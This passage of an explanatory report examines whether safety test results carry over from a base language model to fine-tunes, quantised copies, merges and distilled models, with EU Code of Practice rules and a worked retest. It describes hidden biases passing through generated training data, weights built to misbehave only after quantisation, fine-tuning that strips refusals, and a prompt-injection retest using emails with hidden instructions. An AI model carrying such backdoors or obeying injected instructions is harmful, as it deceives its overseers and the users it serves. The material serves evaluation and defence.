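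The scaling step may be part of the reason. Suppose that in a layer with two coordinates, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (3, 0) in the parent and (0.3, 0) in the child. Both scale to (1, 0), so their similarity is 1, although the child's internal signal is only a tenth as strong. The fingerprint keeps the direction of the refusal signal but not its strength. This makes it good at recognising families, but a tester who wants to know whether the model still refuses has to try harmful prompts on it.

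### Traits that pass through training data

Flaws can also pass between related models without any transfer of weights. In subliminal learning, which researchers described in 2025, a student model picks up a trait by training on text that a teacher model generated, even though the text doesn't visibly express the trait. The effect applies to models that started from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models started from, and let θ₀ + εΔ be the teacher's weights, where Δ is the change that gave it the trait and ε is small. The student, still at θ₀, trains to match the teacher's output on some prompt. If J describes how the output on that prompt responds to each weight, the gap between the two outputs is about εJΔ. One training step of size η then moves the student's weights by ηεJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement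 and the teacher's change is:

Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step moves the student toward the teacher or, at worst, leaves it no closer. This holds for any prompt, so the text need not mention the trait. The argument applies only to small steps and doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its J is different and the overlap can be positive or negative.

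Subliminal learning is an exception to the rule that flaws pass only from parent to child. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same Qwen model, and one of the resulting models has a hidden bias and generates training data for the other. The bias could pass to the second model even if every example that mentions it were removed. Comparing the models' weights would show that they are siblings, but not that one was trained on the other's output. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models start from Qwen weights, and NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data, so widely used products may already meet these conditions. A lineage record for such a model should name the models that generated its training text as well as the one that supplied its weights.

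Gong and colleagues point out that a flaw may not be inherited even if it appears in several descendants of one base model. For example, the descendants might have learned it from the same public dataset after they diverged.

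## Arguing that a derivative inherits a safety claim

Testing a model for severe risks takes weeks, while fine-tuning or quantising it may take an afternoon. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's voluntary code, consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most such tests. A company that makes a derivative therefore has good reason to reuse the tests of the base model. To do so, it has to establish five things:

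1. Evaluators tested the base checkpoint, and it passed. The evidence is a report that identifies the tested files by hash and describes the tests. The report is not enough if it gives only a product name, if the evaluators failed to draw out an ability the model had, or if attacks have improved since.
2. The deployed model descends from that checkpoint. The evidence is a signed record, a comparison of weights or a set of unused embedded keys. The usual mistake is to match the model to the tested checkpoint's family when it really came from a sibling or from the raw pretrained version.
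3. The company knows every modification in between. The evidence is an attestation for each one, or saved checkpoints that let a tester follow the changes. One omitted adapter or merge is enough to defeat this.
4. The claim survives modifications of that kind. The evidence is a retest of the derivative or, failing that, results for similar modifications of similar models. Such results can mislead, because two fine-tunes that look alike on paper can have different effects.
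5. The service runs the model that the testers examined. The evidence is the hashes of the files in use, including adapters and settings, or tests of the live service. An operator who sends some requests to another model breaks the link, as does one who changes the standing instructions.

### Why descent says nothing about survival

Suppose a base model has 100 derivatives, of which 80 kept its refusals and 20 lost them. A good lineage test matches 99% of each group to the base model. Because the match rate is the same in both groups, a match leaves the probability that a derivative kept its refusals at 80%.

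Designers want a fingerprint to survive every modification a thief might try, so a good one looks the same whether or not somebody removed the safeguards. Making the fingerprint more robust therefore doesn't help show that a derivative inherits a safety claim.

Whether a safety claim is likely to survive fine-tuning depends on why the base model passed its assessment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. It lets a developer skip some or all of the risk assessment for a slightly modified model if the reasons for accepting the original "clearly apply to the derivative model". Suppose a base model gives no useful instructions for making a nerve agent. If that is because it lacks the knowledge, fine-tuning it on tax law won't supply that knowledge. But if the model has the knowledge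 and refuses to share it, the claim depends on the refusals, which the same fine-tuning might weaken.

Tests of the released version alone may not show whether a model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. Evaluators also need a version with few or no safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only". If that version also fails to help, and the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the knowledge, the model probably lacks it. A model trained to forget something should be grouped with those that refuse, because Zhong and Raghunathan recovered much of the "forgotten" knowledge from such a model.

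Tests for missing knowledge are often expensive, involving experts and sometimes laboratory trials, but their results carry over to ordinary fine-tunes fairly well. Refusals carry over less reliably, but a few hundred prompts can test them cheaply. A company can therefore reasonably reuse the original model's results on missing knowledge and repeat the refusal tests on the fine-tune.

### From an exact copy to a distilled model

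| Case | Favourable claims that may carry over | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Identical hashes | All, for the settings and tools the evaluators used | None for the weights. Retest if the settings or tools differ |
| Quantised copy | Lack of a dangerous ability | A short retest of refusals and other behaviour, at the precision in service |
| Small documented fine-tune | Lack of abilities unrelated to the training data | All safeguards, plus abilities close to the training data |
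| Undocumented fine-tune | None | Everything the deployment depends on |
| Merge | None by default. Lack of an ability, if every parent lacks it and its tests didn't rely on refusals | All safeguards, plus a check of abilities |
| Distilled model | None from the teacher. From the starting model, only what a documented fine-tune would keep, and less after heavy training | All safeguards and abilities |

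Identical hashes establish descent and show that the weights are unchanged, but the model may still do new things in a new product. For example, a model that was harmless as a chat assistant may cause harm once it can issue refunds. Under the EU's Code, access to additional tools or a large increase in the computing power used to answer each request can require an updated risk report, even if the weights stay the same.

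A quantised copy is often easy to verify. If the rounding method is deterministic, a tester can apply it to the base weights with the same software and check that the result has the same hash as the deployed file. Rounding doesn't add knowledge, so a finding that the model lacks an ability should carry over. Refusals are less certain, because rounding can turn a refusal into compliance where the base model was only slightly more likely to refuse. A hostile publisher could also prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding, so testing the full-precision version isn't enough.

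When a fine-tune is documented, the content of its training data is a better guide to what needs retesting than the size of the run. A short run on a few hundred examples can damage safeguards more than a long run on harmless text. A model fine-tuned on chemistry papers needs new tests of its chemical abilities, and one fine-tuned to follow instructions more readily needs new tests of its refusals.

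A tester may be certain which base model an undocumented fine-tune came from and yet be unable to rely on any of that model's good results. Knowing the lineage can still help the tester find inherited weaknesses and planted backdoors.

A merged model may be unsafe even if all its parents passed the same safety test. Suppose one parent contains the information needed to make a dangerous compound but refuses to provide it, while the other would comply but lacks the information. Both pass because neither gives out the instructions. Their merge might combine the first parent's information with the second's compliance, and testing the parents would not reveal this.

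A distilled model learns its teacher's refusals only to the extent that the training text contains them. The teacher's solutions to math problems contain few refusals, if any, so a student trained on them may answer a harmful question using knowledge from its own starting weights. Tests of DeepSeek's R1 are therefore a poor guide to whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B will refuse a request. Tests of the Qwen model it started from are also a poor guide, because DeepSeek retrained that model heavily.

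### What to assume when the evidence is unclear

Cisco treats models as independent unless a link between them is proven. That default suits a licence dispute, where the accuser should have to prove the copying. A safety evaluator who assumes that a model has inherited a flaw isn't accusing anyone, and at worst runs an unnecessary test. A company that wants credit for the base model's safeguards is making a claim, so it should have to prove that its own model inherited them.

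| Question | Assume, in doubt | Evidence that would change the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the base model's licence apply? | No | Documentation, matching hashes or a detailed comparison of layers |
| Does the derivative have the base model's known flaw? | Yes | Tests in which the known attack and close variants fail |
| Does it have the base model's dangerous ability? | Yes | Ability tests that make a serious effort to draw it out |
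| Does it have the base model's safeguard? | No | A retest of the derivative |
| Does it lack an ability that the base model lacked? | No, unless the full list of modifications makes a gain implausible | Ability tests on both models |

The assumptions that a derivative inherits its parent's flaws but not its safeguards are rules for deciding what to test. They make sense even though flaws don't always pass down and safeguards often do, because missing a flaw is usually far worse than running an unnecessary retest.

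One objection is that the rules penalize disclosure, because only companies that name their base model have to address its known flaws. The remedy is to give a model of unknown origin no inherited safety credit and to test it against the attacks known to work on each plausible parent, so that hiding the base takes more work than declaring it.

A developer who has improved a model's safeguards gets no credit for it at first. This is another objection, but the developer presumably measured the improvement and can publish the results.

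### What the EU Code accepts

The Code of Practice gives companies a formal way to rely on an assessment of another model, but its safety chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Nearly all the derivatives on Hugging Face fall outside the chapter.

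The drafters first framed the idea in terms of descent, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers to "safe originator models". METR's template, which draws mainly on that draft, calls their counterparts "safely derived models" and exempts them from outside assessment, along with models similar to other safe models. Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), welcomed the third draft's attempt to avoid duplicated work on derived models. The final Code has one category, the "similarly safe or safer model", and METR (2025) adopted that term in its August template update.

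Under the final text, the provider first needs a "safe reference model" for the risk in question, such as help with cyberattacks. A model qualifies if it meets all these conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has its safety report.
- The provider has enough insight into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
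- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three criteria:

- After looking for risks, the provider doesn't foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
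- The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The provider has to leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know when it judges the benchmark scores, the known differences between the models and how well it understands the reference model. A model can be similarly safe for one risk but not for another.

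The EU Code of Practice doesn't include descent among its criteria for relying on another model's safety assessment. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the assessment of Opus, whether or not Sonnet contains any of Opus's weights. Proof of descent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient under the Code, though a full record of modifications helps a provider list the differences between the models.

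The rules have two weak points for derivatives. A reference model released before July 2025 need not have been through the Code's own assessment, so the argument can start from a model that nobody tested to that standard. The last criterion also depends on what the provider knows. Suppose a company builds on a published fine-tune of a reference model without knowing that the publisher weakened its refusals. Capability benchmarks would show little or no difference. The company should still catch the problem, because the exemptions don't remove its duty to test its own safeguards against attack, and because the known effects of fine-tuning are arguably reasonable grounds for suspicion.

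#### Who can rely on it, and what they save

The Code automatically assumes that a provider has enough insight into its own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. A customer with only query access can't meet that standard. Neither can a provider that downloads open weights if the developer keeps the other necessary information private, though the provider may still try to show that it knows enough.

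A model that meets the criteria saves its provider several kinds of work:

- It need not bring in independent evaluators before release.
- It need not give outside researchers free access to the model after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months, which otherwise applies to its most capable models. For this exemption, the model has to be similarly safe for every risk identified.
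- It need not publish a summary of the model's safety report.

The provider still has to write the report and explain in it how both models meet the criteria. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. A provider therefore needs to record which reference model each of its models relies on, and for which risks.

The March 2025 draft also addressed companies that modify another company's model. The drafters wrote that these companies' duties should extend only to their modifications, "as appropriate". That limit is sensible, but if fine-tuning weakens a safeguard, the modification caused the loss, even though another company built the safeguard.

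#### The Code in 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In February 2026, the AI Office set up a taskforce for the Code's 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). At its July meeting, the taskforce discussed how to carry out the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The chairs had recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

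In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's online copy still contained the three criteria, but its wording differed from the 2025 PDF in two places. The online copy requires the benchmarks to measure both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. It also omits design details and "affordances", such as access to tools, from the differences that a provider must consider. Under that wording, new tools would matter only if they gave the provider other grounds for concern. A provider should check the Commission's current official text before relying on either version.

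### A worked example

Suppose an online shop buys a customer-service model from a supplier. The supplier says that it fine-tuned a well-tested chat model on 20,000 support conversations. The shop wants to reuse three findings about the chat model:

- It can't give a novice significant help in producing a dangerous pathogen.
- It refuses about 98% of requests for help with fraud.
- It ignores instructions hidden in the emails it reads.

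Testers put the probability of descent at 92%, the figure from the earlier calculation for a match by the best weight-based test when one suspect in ten is a derivative. They judge that each finding has a 90% chance of surviving this kind of fine-tuning. For any one finding, the probability that the model descends from the tested checkpoint *and* the finding survived is:

0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828, or about 83%

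If there is a 92% chance that the model descends from the checkpoint and a 90% chance that a given safety finding survived the modifications, the argument supports that finding with a probability of at most 83%, because its other steps must also hold. If there is also a 97% chance that the original test was right, a 95% chance that the list of modifications is complete and a 98% chance that the service runs the examined model, the figure falls to about 75%. Each probability assumes that the steps before it hold. If the three findings survive or fail independently, the chance that the model descends from the checkpoint and all three survived is 0.92 × 0.90³, or 67%.

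None of these figures is the probability that the finding holds for the shop's model. A model with a different parent might also refuse to help with fraud, but the tests of the chat model would not be evidence that it does.

Even a signed record from the supplier that made descent certain would raise the 83% only to 90%. To go higher, the shop needs evidence about what the fine-tuning did.

It can get that evidence from a paired retest, in which testers give the same prompts to the chat model and the shop's live service, using the shop's standing instructions for both. For the third finding, they write 300 different emails, each with a hidden instruction, and the service obeys none of them. By the 3/n limit used earlier for false matches, the true failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

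The retest also helps show how much the lineage evidence adds. Suppose a model that kept the trait fails 0.1% of the time, and one that lost it fails 1% of the time. The chance of a clean result is 74% for the first and 4.9% for the second, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the service has the trait by about 15. With the lineage evidence, the probability starts at 83% and rises to nearly 99%. Without it, starting from 50%, the probability would rise to 94%.

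The 1% limit applies only to emails like the ones in the test. Three hundred rewordings of one email would count for little more than a single trial, and an attacker who keeps trying new wordings may do much better than the test emails did. Even for similar emails, 1% may be too high, because a shop that received 500 a day could average as many as five failures daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

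The fraud test goes less well. On 300 requests, the chat model helps with 6 and the service helps with 21:

| | Service refuses | Service helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model refuses | 277 | 17 |
| Chat model helps | 2 | 4 |

The chat model refuses 98% of the requests, matching the original report, which suggests that the retest is comparable. The service refuses 93%. The two models differ on 19 requests, and in 17 of those cases the service answers and the chat model refuses. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of the 19 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided against the service would be about 1 in 2,700. Comparing the two totals without pairing the prompts would give a chance of about 1 in 600. The shop should drop the inherited finding, ask the supplier to restore the refusals, and then test again.

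Repeating the pathogen study would cost far more, and support conversations are unlikely to teach a model virology. The testers instead run both models on short benchmarks of biology and general ability, making sure refusals don't hide what either model knows. If the service scores no higher than the chat model, the shop can reasonably keep relying on the original study. The comparison would support this even if the 92% turned out to be wrong about the parent, provided the benchmarks would reveal a model that knows more than the chat model.
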